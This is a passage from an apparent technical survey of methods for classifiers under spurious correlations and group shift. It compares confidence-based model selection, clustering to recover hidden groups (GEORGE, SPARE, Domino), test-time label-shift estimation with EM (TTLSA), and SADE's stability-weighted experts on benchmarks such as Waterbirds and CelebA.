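The ECE of 89% in the first row of the table means that the language models were almost always confident and almost always wrong. Fine-tuning on a shortcut was one cause, but the same models also did badly without any fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.11 and an ECE of 70% on the mathematics task when the user's opinion was usually wrong. Equal weights raised the AUROC to 0.61 and cut the ECE to 15%.

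In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one experiment, the prompt attributed the correct answer to a professor. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with this hint and wrong without it. They interrupted the reasoning after each step, made the model answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities were. Confidence was typically high from the early steps in shortcut responses, but rose gradually in the others.

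For one small model, this early confidence separated shortcut responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics and 0.64 in code. When the model was asked whether its answer would pass a check, the AUROC was 0.28 in mathematics and 0.14 in code, meaning that it usually reported *less* confidence when it had used the shortcut. A rule that selects the most confident response could therefore favor or avoid shortcuts, depending on which measure of confidence it uses.

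Pooling confidence over many inputs, as COSMOS does, may not help with language models either. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that confidence only weakly predicted whether a small vision-language model answered questions about real-world photographs correctly. In ordinary classification, many inputs provide evidence about one decision boundary because a label such as "dog" means the same thing for every image. But option A means something different in each multiple-choice question, so confidence in A on one question provides no evidence about A on the next.

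## Whether clusters match the subpopulations

Even where confidence is informative, COSMOS depends on its clusters. It averages confidence over each cluster to reduce noise, and it uses the cluster in place of the missing group label. Larger clusters reduce noise more but are more likely to mix groups that need different classifiers.

### Larger clusters reduce noise but not impurity

Take the earlier example, in which the better candidate is more confident by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Let this be the robust classifier's lead on minority inputs, and suppose that on majority inputs the ERM model leads by 0.10, with the same spread. Averaging over 50 inputs divides independent noise by $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. If a share $q$ of the cluster belongs to the majority, however, the average difference in favor of the robust classifier is

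$$(1-q)\times0.05-q\times0.10=0.05-0.15\,q .$$

It turns negative once majority inputs make up more than a third of the cluster. The table gives the chance that the minority inputs in the cluster get the robust classifier.

| Share of majority inputs | Cluster of 50 | Cluster of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.01% |

Choosing a classifier separately for each input would give the robust one to 63% of the minority inputs. Minority inputs therefore do much worse in an evenly split cluster of 50 inputs than with no clustering, and a cluster of 500 gives them the wrong classifier almost every time.

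The sevenfold reduction is also optimistic, because the inputs in a cluster are similar and their noise is probably correlated. If the noise in any two inputs has a correlation of only 0.1, averaging over 50 inputs reduces the standard deviation about threefold, and adding more barely helps.

### Which features to cluster

With two labels, an ERM model's logits amount to one number, the evidence for "waterbird" over "landbird". If that number depends mostly on the background, a waterbird on land scores like a landbird on land, and K-means puts both in the same cluster even though they need different classifiers. *Cluster Paths* (2025) shows a similar effect in the hidden layers of a network trained on animal pictures with a colored patch as the shortcut. Clusters of the network's features split almost entirely by patch color. Their purity was 0.96 on test images where color still matched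 the animal, but 0.54 on images where it no longer did.

A network's hidden features usually retain more information than its logits. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) argues that if an ERM model is more accurate on one group than on another group of the same class, its features must separate the two to some extent. If both groups had the same distribution in feature space, the model would be equally accurate on them. But this argument compares groups within a known class, and test inputs have no labels.

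Features from a general pretrained network, which COSMOS uses for images, do not depend on what the ERM model learned to ignore, but they may group images by something irrelevant to the task. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared representations across many datasets, each with a known group on which a model did badly. For natural images, two general pretrained networks beat the trained classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, measured by the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belonged to the known group. The gap was much smaller where a spurious correlation caused the errors, presumably because a model that relies on a feature also represents it.

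Finding hidden groups is hard with any representation. In 1,235 test cases, Domino found the true group 36% of the time, while earlier methods found it at most 23% of the time.

### GEORGE: clustering within each class

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, looks for hidden groups in labeled training data and then trains a robust classifier on them:

1. Train an ERM model and take the features from its last hidden layer.
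2. Compress the features, either with UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points together, or by keeping only the direction that separates the classes.
3. Cluster each class separately with a Gaussian mixture. Choose the number of clusters, from two to ten, by the *silhouette score*, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. With UMAP features, also split each cluster into five and keep the pieces that improve the score.
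4. Run group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the version of the model with the best validation accuracy on its worst cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues first tried standard methods such as K-means, which often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. The table shows how well GEORGE's best-matching cluster recovered each group. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the cluster. BiT is a general pretrained image network.

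| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Rare digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Blond men, ERM features | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, BiT features | 6% | 93% | 68% |

The clusters capture most minority examples, but those built from ERM features usually contain more majority examples than minority ones. They still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA it rose only from 40.3% to 53.7%, which is lower than group DRO achieved using the two classes, or even random subsets, as groups. Clustering BiT features instead gave 87.3% on CelebA, close to the 89.3% reached with true group labels.

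BiT features did worse than ERM features on the other datasets, though, and never put the 8s in a cluster of their own. The silhouette score could not have guided the choice of features. It measures how compact and well separated clusters are, but such clusters need not be the relevant ones, and it was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT did better.

Precision also depends on the mix. The figures for waterbirds imply that the cluster includes about a fifth of the waterbirds on water. If waterbirds were equally common on both backgrounds, the same cluster would have a precision of about 82% instead of 19%. With fixed clusters, precision for minority inputs is therefore lowest when those inputs are rarest, and confidence averaged over a low-precision cluster will tend to favor the ERM model.

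The same caution applies to *purity*, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common group. *SAGE* reports an average purity above 90% for its clusters of CLIP features on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on the Waterbirds training mix, one cluster per class would have a purity of 95% without separating the backgrounds.

### What later work found about recovered groups

Better groups can help a great deal. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) clusters the network's outputs within each class after the first one or two passes through the data. It proves, for a simple network, that a spurious feature's early contribution to the output grows with how many more examples it appears in with one label than with the other. In Waterbirds, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear against land, so the early output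 mostly reflects the background. Clustering that output within a class therefore separates the majority group from the minority group.

The SPARE method then samples small clusters more often in training. It reached 91.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Group DRO reached 87.6% when trained on SPARE's groups and 76.2% when trained on GEORGE's, an 11.4-point difference due to the grouping alone. On a dataset of cars with two spurious features, SPARE scored 76.9% on the worst group and GEORGE 35.2%. On photographs of insects and frogs, where leaves were the shortcut, SPARE recovered 92.8% of minority examples and GEORGE 85.4%. In the benchmark experiments, SPARE used group-labeled validation data to choose when to cluster.

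Automatic clustering was less dependable in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which tested SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps of a network's decisions. It almost never gave usable group labels, while a person who inspected the plots and drew the clusters by hand did far better. UMAP also tended to split the majority group into pieces.

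A cluster can also cover only part of a group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that models that do badly on a discovered subset often do not do badly on the whole group the subset seems to represent. The mismatch may not always matter for choosing a classifier. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024), 91.7% of the misgrouped CelebA examples were women with short hair whom the method had placed with men. If the shortcut classifier also confuses these women with men, that grouping could be useful.

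Some uses of clusters do not require them to be pure. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) divide each class of the validation data into two sets whose minority shares differ by 28.7 percentage points on average, then tune for accuracy on the worst set. Because accuracy on a set is linear in its mix of subpopulations, even impure sets can reveal that a model relies on the spurious correlation. Choosing a classifier for each cluster requires purer clusters, since every misplaced input may get the wrong classifier.

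### Separate heads for hidden groups

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the classifier. Its neural classification tree starts as a network with one output head per class, trained for one to three passes. The tree then splits each class into an "easy" group of examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" group of those it misclassified. Each group gets its own head, and training continues with the groups as labels. The tree can split once more in the same way.

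At test time, all the final heads score the input in parallel. The highest-scoring head determines the label and indicates the likely group, so no separate step is needed to choose a head.

Early mistakes are a useful signal if the network first learns the shortcut. Let $\rho$ be the majority share in training, and suppose that the early prediction follows the spurious feature except with probability $\epsilon$. The minority's share of the mistakes is then

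$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)} .$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the minority subpopulation makes up 72% of the hard group, compared with 5% of the data. On Waterbirds test images, the hard landbird head captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, while the easy one kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. At these rates, at least 91% of the landbirds in the hard group would be on water if the mix were even, but this lower bound falls to 36% at the training mix.

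The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. ExMap clusters heat maps of the network's decisions. The rare-digit task separates digits below five from the rest, and most of the 8s are removed from the training data. The SPARE figures come from Yang and colleagues, and the others come from Garg and colleagues.

| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Rare digit | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
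| ERM | none | 63.3 | 40.3 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 76.4 |
| Classification tree | none | 88.0 | 86.1 | 93.7 | 72.9 |
| ExMap | none | 92.5 | 84.4 | 96.7 | not reported |
| SPARE | validation | 91.6 | 90.3 | not reported | 83.0 |
| Group DRO | training | 90.7 | 89.3 | 96.8 | 78.5 |

The tree does much better than GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA but worse on both digit tasks. On skin-lesion images, it barely improves on ERM (AUROC of 0.924 against 0.922 on images without the spurious colored patch). On the rare-digit task, early mistakes are a weaker signal because ERM already classifies many of the 8s correctly.

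New heads alone are not enough, since the tree's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 42.3% when the rest of the network was frozen. The heads must also produce comparable scores, a requirement that also makes confidence-based selection fragile. Garg and colleagues cite positive gaps between the highest and second-highest scores as evidence that the comparison works, but these gaps are positive by definition, even when the wrong head scores highest.

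### What one shared classifier loses

Garg and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy a single classifier loses. In their example, an input has a spurious feature and a core feature, both normally distributed with variance one. The core feature has mean $+\mu_c$ for one label and $-\mu_c$ for the other. The spurious feature has mean $\pm\mu_s$, with the same sign as the core feature's mean in the majority and the opposite sign in the minority.

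A linear classifier for the majority adds the two features, weighted by $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$. A classifier for the minority subtracts the spurious feature instead. Each has an error rate of $\Phi\bigl(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2}\bigr)$ on its own group, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a single linear classifier, any weight on the spurious feature helps one group and hurts the other, so the lowest worst-group error comes from ignoring it. That error is $\Phi(-\mu_c)$, and the loss from sharing is

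$$\Delta=\Phi(-\mu_c)-\Phi\Bigl(-\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2}\Bigr).$$

For $\mu_s=2$ and $\mu_c=1$, the error rates are 15.9% and 1.3%, a gap of 14.6 points.

Separate heads cannot remove this gap in Garg and colleagues' own example, contrary to what the paper claims. At an even mix, the spurious feature carries no information about the label, so no rule that considers one input at a time can have an average error below 15.9%. Its worst-group error is at least as high as its average error, however many heads it has. The 14.6-point gap is the reduction in error that comes from knowing the group.

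If all the inputs in a batch come from the same group, the batch can reveal which group it is. In a minority-only batch, the two features tend to have opposite signs, which is visible without labels. Identifying each input's group in a mixed batch is harder. On Waterbirds, the background is easy to recognize, but once it is known, deciding whether an image belongs to the minority is the same task as classifying the bird.

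Clusters that perfectly matched the four Waterbirds groups would separate waterbirds from landbirds, so all the images in a cluster would have the same correct label. Giving them all the cluster's most common prediction would usually be more accurate than using the best candidate's prediction for each image. Imperfect clusters can still help if the pretrained features contain information about the birds that the candidates miss.

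### Hidden groups in text

Text groups often depend on a few words. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes the usual MultiNLI groups, which are defined by whether a sentence pair contains a negation word. A general text embedding also reflects topic and style, so two sentences containing "never" may lie far apart. This is a plausible reason clustering did not help COSMOS on MultiNLI.

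A model's mistakes can also be a poor guide to subpopulations. Ghaznavi and colleagues classify MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, where inputs with some attribute are rare, and CivilComments as class imbalance, where one label is rare. A model's errors may then reflect the rare class or attribute without revealing a shortcut. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that one method split MultiNLI data into two groups with significantly different label proportions. It also proves that a split into majority and minority can fail when there are several spurious features.

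Some recent results are better. The study that misgrouped short-haired women recovered more than 80% of the minority examples in CivilComments. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, recovered six of the dataset's eight identity categories without demographic labels. A simpler search for words associated with the label found none of the categories, and its top ten words were all insults.

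In the *UNMASK* experiments, knowing the shortcut was not enough to determine how to remove it. Retraining the last layer worked best on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of about 72%, but was no better than ERM on sentence-pair tasks. Garg and colleagues leave text to future work.

### Hard and soft assignment

COSMOS uses *hard* assignment, in which every input belongs to exactly one cluster and gets that cluster's classifier. An input halfway between two clusters is treated as if its group were certain. *Soft* assignment gives it a share in each cluster $c$, for example according to its distance from the center $\mu_c$:

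$$r_c(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-\mu_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the shares change. One can then average the clusters' confidence differences, weighted by these shares, and pick the classifier that the average favors.

Soft shares can account for the size of each classifier's advantage. In the Waterbirds example, ERM is 3.8 points more accurate on majority inputs, and the robust classifier is 10.7 points more accurate on minority inputs. The robust classifier is therefore better whenever an input's chance of belonging to the minority exceeds $3.8/(3.8+10.7)$, or 26%. At a chance of 40%, hard assignment would treat the input as a majority one and use ERM, although the robust classifier is 2.0 points more accurate on such inputs. In practice, the rule can use only differences in confidence, which may misstate the differences in accuracy.

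Soft shares do not make the clusters purer. Suppose two equally large groups are normally distributed along one feature, with means two standard deviations apart. Splitting them at the midpoint gives clusters that are 84% pure. If we instead average over all inputs, weighting each by its probability of belonging to one group, only about 77% of the weight comes from that group. It may therefore be better to measure confidence on the inputs near each cluster's center and use soft shares only to combine the results.

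Sohoni and colleagues prove a more favorable result for training. They weight each example's loss by how much more likely the input is in a group than in its class as a whole, which gives an unbiased estimate of the group's average loss even if no example's group is certain. The proof requires the true probability of the whole input, which distances in a compressed feature space do not provide. The weights resemble those in the distribution-weighted combination but lack its guarantee, because groups with different labels have different $p(y\mid x)$.

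The experimental evidence is indirect. Domino fits a soft-membership mixture model to the features, labels and predictions together. Given the same features, it was about twice as precise as GEORGE at finding rare groups and groups with noisy labels. Where a spurious correlation caused the errors, sorting examples by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model, but that sorting requires the labels that are missing at test time.

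## Estimating the test mix from unlabeled inputs

Estimating how common each group is in the whole test set is easier than assigning every input to a group, as a clustering method must, because errors on individual inputs can cancel. The methods in this section fit a mix, or a set of weights, to the unlabeled test set, whereas the distribution-weighted combination described earlier fixes its weights before any test data arrive.

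### The effect of the mix on one prediction

In one photograph, the shape of a bird on water favors "landbird" by two to one. The calculation used earlier for the blurred bird gives a probability of "waterbird" of about 0.90 if 95% of birds on water are waterbirds, 0.33 if half are, and 0.03 if 5% are.

A model fitted to the first mix assigns a probability of 90% to "waterbird" in all three cases. A few hundred other photographs from the same test set contain information about which case applies, but the photograph itself does not.

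### Test-time label-shift adaptation

Sun and colleagues build on this calculation in a method called test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA). Ordinary label-shift methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This assumption fails for waterbirds as a class if more of them appear on land in the test data, but it can still hold for waterbirds on land. TTLSA therefore treats each pair of label and background, $g=(y,z)$, as its own class. As before, $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the source data and $\beta_g$ is its unknown share of the test data.

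1. Train one network on source data to predict the group. The training loss adds $\log\alpha_g$ to each group's score (*logit adjustment*), so the scores themselves describe a balanced mix and the network has less reason to rely on a shortcut. Adding $\log\alpha_g$ back recovers the probabilities for the source mix.
2. Calibrate these probabilities on held-out source data. *Bias-corrected temperature scaling* fits a temperature $T$ and one number $b_g$ per group:
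$$p_s(g\mid x)\propto \exp\bigl(s_g(x)/T+b_g\bigr).$$
3. Divide by the source proportions:
$$r_g(x)=\frac{p_s(g\mid x)}{\alpha_g}.$$
By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the image within group $g$, so there is no need to model how images are distributed.
4. Estimate $\beta$ with *expectation-maximization* (EM). Start from $\beta=\alpha$ and alternate between computing group probabilities for the $N$ test inputs and averaging them:
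$$q_n(g)=\frac{\beta_g\,r_g(x_n)}{\sum_h \beta_h\,r_h(x_n)},\qquad \beta_g\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N q_n(g).$$
5. For each input, add up the final probabilities over backgrounds and predict the label with the largest total.

The best-fitting biases in the second step make the average predicted probability of each group on the held-out data equal to the group's actual share there. The first EM update takes the same average over the test inputs, so if the test mix is the same as the source mix, the estimate stays close to its starting value. Temperature scaling alone does not guarantee this.

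### EM by hand

Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of birds, all on water, so only two groups matter. In the source data, 95% of birds on water were waterbirds. In 50 of the photographs, the bird's shape favors "waterbird" by nine to one, and in the other 50 it favors "landbird" by nine to one.

The first step starts from a waterbird share of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. For the first 50 photographs, the odds of "waterbird" are $19\times9=171$ to 1, a probability of 0.994. For the other 50, they are $19/9\approx2.1$ to 1, a probability of 0.679. The average probability, 0.84, becomes the new share.

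Further steps give 0.67, 0.57 and 0.52, and the estimate converges to 0.50. At that value the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.50, so the next step leaves it unchanged. The unadapted model labels all 100 birds as waterbirds, while the adapted model labels the 50 that look like landbirds as landbirds.

EM climbs the log-likelihood of the test inputs, which is, up to a constant,

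$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_{n=1}^N\log\sum_g\beta_g\,r_g(x_n).$$

The inner sum is linear in $\beta$, so the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions and is therefore concave. The possible mixes form a convex set, so EM cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The maximum is unique as long as no group's ratios $r_g$ are a linear combination of the other groups' ratios. If the network cannot distinguish two groups, their ratios are equal, and the test inputs determine only their combined share.

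Small test sets make the estimate noisy. In the example, its standard error is 7.8 percentage points with 64 photographs and 2.8 with 512. Sun and colleagues also describe a version with a Dirichlet prior, which adds imaginary examples to each group's expected count. With one imaginary example for each of four groups, a group absent from a batch of 64 gets a share of 1/68 instead of zero.

The main alternative to EM uses a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each label to inputs of each true class. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds as "waterbird". If it gives that label to half of the test photographs, the waterbird share $\beta$ solves $0.9\beta+0.1(1-\beta)=0.5$. Sun and colleagues chose EM because earlier work had found it much better than the confusion-matrix method when the classifier is calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation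 With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a third estimator, LEIP, which consistently outperformed EM on two image datasets under different calibrations and levels of shift.

### From an estimated mix to a choice of classifier

TTLSA uses a single network rather than choosing among candidates, but that network can produce the predictions of several classifiers. Setting $\beta=\alpha$ gives the predictions of a model fitted to the training mix, and setting equal shares for all groups gives those of a robust classifier. The estimated mix can fall between these two mixes or beyond them, for example when minority groups make up most of the test set.

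An estimated mix also helps in choosing between classifiers that are already trained. Of the two Waterbirds classifiers compared at the start, ERM is the better choice when the majority share exceeds 74%. The two accuracies are close near this threshold, so if a five-point error in the estimate leads to the wrong choice, it lowers accuracy by at most about 0.7 points. Finding the threshold requires measuring each classifier's accuracy on each group, using held-out data with group labels.

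### Results on 21 mixes

Sun and colleagues first tested TTLSA on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and each image is red or green. Each label was paired with its own color, and 95% of the training images had the color paired with their label. They measured AUROC on 21 test mixes, ranging from one in which every image has the paired color to one in which none does.

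The AUROC of ERM falls steadily as the test mix moves away from the training mix. It stays nearly flat for two robust baselines, one trained on equally many examples from every group and the other using the logit-adjusted network without EM. TTLSA has a U-shaped curve that touches the better robust baseline at an even mix, where color carries no information about the label. The curve rises toward both ends because color nearly determines the label there, matching it at one end and mismatching it at the other. An oracle given the true mix has the highest curve, and TTLSA comes closer to it with batches of 512 test images than with batches of 64.

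The pattern was the same on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the spurious attribute was the patient's sex. The task suits the method because sex is easier to recognize from these images (AUROC 0.973) than the disease (0.861). Without calibration, all methods did worse, and TTLSA fell far behind the oracle. Both use the same network, so calibration seems to matter mainly for estimating the mix.

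Sun and colleagues created the mixes by changing only the proportions of the groups, so $p(x\mid y,z)$ stays fixed. Data from a different hospital would be a harder test.

### Results on the usual benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. "Balanced subset" is ERM on equally many examples from each group.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Balanced subset | TTLSA |
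|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.8 / 95.9 | 87.4 / 94.7 | 87.1 / 93.4 | 84.7 / 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.8 / 93.2 | 88.0 / 93.1 | 88.9 / 93.5 | 88.4 / 95.2 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 / 82.7 | 76.8 / 81.2 | 67.9 / 72.2 | 76.3 / 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 68.2 / 88.0 | 79.7 / 84.5 | 76.6 / 79.6 | 79.3 / 85.0 |

Each cell combines results from two separately tuned versions of a method. In the last column, the worst-group figure comes from the network without EM and the average figure from the full method, so no single model achieves both. When the full method uses the network tuned for the worst group, accuracy on blond men in CelebA falls from 84.7% to 51.3%. Blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, so a model that adapts to the test mix requires much stronger evidence before it predicts "blond" for a man. This raises average accuracy but makes TTLSA a poor choice when the goal is worst-group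 accuracy.

On CelebA and MultiNLI, the mix hardly changes between training and test, so TTLSA and ERM have similar average accuracy. On Waterbirds, TTLSA is 2.0 points better than ERM. The network without EM averages about 94.0%, calculated from its group accuracies, so EM accounts for at most 1.2 points of the gain, and perhaps less. For a fixed network and a recognizable background, a different mix only moves the threshold between the two labels, which raises accuracy on one kind of bird and lowers it on the other. The full method is better for both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, so some of the gain probably comes from the separate tuning.

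On CivilComments, ERM has higher average accuracy than TTLSA (88.0% against 85.0%). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the largest group growing from 55% of the source data to 65% of the test data, which favors ERM because it learns features that suit one dominant group. Another possible cause is that EM overestimated the share of toxic comments. That would fit the results by group, since TTLSA gains 15 to 19 points over ERM on toxic comments and loses 4 to 8 on the much more common non-toxic ones. Running the oracle on CivilComments could help show which explanation is right, but Sun and colleagues ran it only on Colored MNIST and CheXpert.

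### The need for group labels and fixed groups

TTLSA requires training examples labeled with both the class and the spurious attribute. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the number of attribute labels needed by training a model on a small labeled part of the data to predict the attribute for the rest. With attribute labels for one training example in sixteen, worst-group accuracy rose slightly on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. It fell from 84.7% to 77.2% on CelebA and from 79.3% to 66.6% on CivilComments, so their conclusion that accuracy "barely drops" holds for only two of the four datasets. They also kept a fully labeled validation set.

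Clusters cannot simply replace the missing group labels. If a cluster contains more than one group, as GEORGE's cluster for waterbirds on land does, its contents change with the mix, which violates the assumption that each group stays the same. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* avoids group labels by relearning the spurious feature on the test set (see the next section).

Assuming a fixed $p(x\mid y,z)$ becomes more plausible as $z$ includes more of what can change, such as the season or the camera. But the number of groups then grows quickly. A binary label and ten binary attributes give 2,048 groups, many of which would have few or no training examples.

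*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends EM to a kind of shift that combines label shift with covariate shift, and to labels that need not come from a finite set of classes.

### When the background is known at test time

Sometimes the spurious attribute comes with the test input, as a patient's age usually does. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) and Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, use this extra information but keep the assumption that $p(x\mid y,z)$ is fixed. Cheng and colleagues write the ratio of a group's share in the test data to its share in the source data as

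$$\frac{p_t(y,z)}{p_s(y,z)}=e^{a_y+c_y z}.$$

With two labels and two backgrounds, this gives four adjustable numbers for four groups, so the formula doesn't restrict the possible shifts. It does when $z$ has many values, as with age in years.

The method fits an ordinary classifier to the source data, then chooses $a_y$ and $c_y$ to best predict whether each input came from the source or the test set. The solution is unique if no source input has a completely certain label and if, for enough different backgrounds, the rest of the image still carries information about the label.

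On Waterbirds, Cheng and colleagues reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the unadjusted classifier and 93.6% for one trained with the test labels. They estimated that 24.1% of the test birds were waterbirds (95% confidence interval 21.7% to 25.4%), close to the true share of 22.2%. Averaging the unadjusted probabilities, which amounts to stopping after one EM step, gave an estimate of 31.6%. The confidence interval can show whether the estimate is precise enough to decide between two candidate classifiers.

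A group that is completely absent from the source data causes a different problem. TTLSA would have to divide by a source share of zero. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider the case where waterbirds on water are missing from the source. They train a classifier to tell source photographs on water from test photographs on water. All the source ones show landbirds, so a kind of image that is much more common in the test set probably shows a waterbird. If $\kappa(x)$ is the probability that a photograph on water came from the source, then

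$$P(\text{landbird}\mid x,\text{water})\;\propto\;\frac{\kappa(x)}{1-\kappa(x)},$$

where the constant depends on how many landbirds on water the test set contains.

Finding that number requires a further assumption, because some of the unfamiliar images could be offset by a different number of landbirds. It is enough that some kinds of image occur among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water, or that the missing group's share is known in advance. Ying and colleagues found that their method beat both an unadjusted classifier and ordinary label-shift correction on synthetic and real data. Their method handles one missing group, but the harder version of Waterbirds used to test DivDis lacks two.

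### SADE weights experts by the stability of their predictions

The mix can also be used without ever being estimated. *Long-tailed recognition* deals with training sets in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, address the case where the class proportions at test time are unknown. Their method, SADE, trains three classifiers, called experts, on top of shared early layers. Let $f$ be the list of class frequencies in training, $\bar f$ the same list in reverse order, and $v_k$ the scores of expert $k$. The experts minimize cross-entropy (CE) on differently adjusted scores:

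$$\mathrm{CE}(v_1),\qquad \mathrm{CE}(v_2+\log f),\qquad \mathrm{CE}(v_3+\log f-\lambda\log\bar f).$$

The adjustments apply only during training. The first expert, called "forward", learns the training proportions. The second expert's loss accounts for some classes being more common, so its scores reflect an even mix. The scores of the third expert, called "backward", reflect a mix in which the rare classes are common. On ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes, the forward expert correctly classified 68.8% of images in classes with over 100 training examples and 17.2% in classes with fewer than 20. The backward expert correctly classified 43.4% in the larger classes and 53.9% in the smaller ones.

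At test time, SADE freezes the experts and learns only three weights, which sum to one. It alters each test image twice at random by cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colors. It then computes the blended prediction $\hat y=\operatorname{softmax}(w_1v_1+w_2v_2+w_3v_3)$ for both versions and maximizes their average inner product:

$$\max_w\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \hat y_n^{(1)}\cdot\hat y_n^{(2)} .$$

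This tracks the mix because experts are more stable on the classes they are good at. On ImageNet-LT, the similarity between an expert's two predictions on common classes was 0.60 for the forward expert and 0.52 for the backward expert. On rare classes, it was 0.43 for the forward expert and 0.58 for the backward expert. By these figures, the backward expert is more stable overall when rare classes make up more than about 35% of the images in a test set containing only common and rare classes.

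The learned weights changed with the test set's class mix, as intended. When the most common class was 50 times as frequent as the rarest, with classes ranked in the same order as in training, the weights were 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. With the order reversed, they were 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56. The weights were almost equal when all classes were equally common.

The objective also rewards confidence. With two labels, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) for both versions give an inner product of 0.82, while predictions of (0.6, 0.4) for both give only 0.52, although the predictions are equally stable in the two cases. SADE can therefore favor an overconfident expert, much as COSMOS can.

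Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that relates stability to $I(\hat Y;Y)-H(\hat Y)$, the mutual information between predictions and true labels minus the entropy of the predictions. They assume that two altered versions of an image are as different as two independent images of the same class, which is rarely true when the alterations are crops and color changes. They also assume that every prediction is a vector of length one, but a softmax output is shorter unless it puts all the probability on one class.

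The quantity in the theorem equals $-H(\hat Y\mid Y)$, which is highest when predictions do not vary within a class. A model that gives every image the same label with certainty reaches this maximum and is perfectly stable, but it is useless. SADE is partly protected against this failure because it adjusts only three weights and stops when any of them falls to 0.05.

### SADE on different class proportions

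The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-LT. The number in each heading is the ratio between the most and least common class. "Reversed" means classes rare in training are common in the test set. The last four rows start from the same three SADE experts.

| | As in training, 50 | As in training, 10 | Even | Reversed, 10 | Reversed, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
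| LADE, given the true test proportions | 65.8 | 60.6 | 52.3 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| Experts with equal weights | 65.5 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 49.8 |
| Proportions estimated by confusion matrix | 69.1 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| Tent | 68.0 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 50.6 | 45.7 |
| SADE | 69.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

The stability weights raise accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points on the uneven mixes but don't improve it on the even one. Much of SADE's advantage over ordinary training comes from the varied experts. Even with equal weights, they are 22 points more accurate than ordinary training on the most reversed mix. As with TTLSA, adaptation lowers accuracy on whatever is rare in the test set. On the first mix, for example, accuracy on the classes with the fewest training examples falls from 44.1% to 33.1%.

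Explicit estimation does badly here even when the test mix is uniform, probably because it has to estimate 1,000 proportions, while SADE learns three weights. But this comparison is weak evidence against TTLSA, because it used the confusion-matrix method rather than EM with calibrated probabilities, and because Waterbirds has only four groups.

### Classes are not groups of label and background

SADE's three experts are trained for different class proportions. None of them is designed for a test set that has the usual numbers of waterbirds and landbirds but shows every bird on the wrong background, because that shift leaves the class proportions unchanged.

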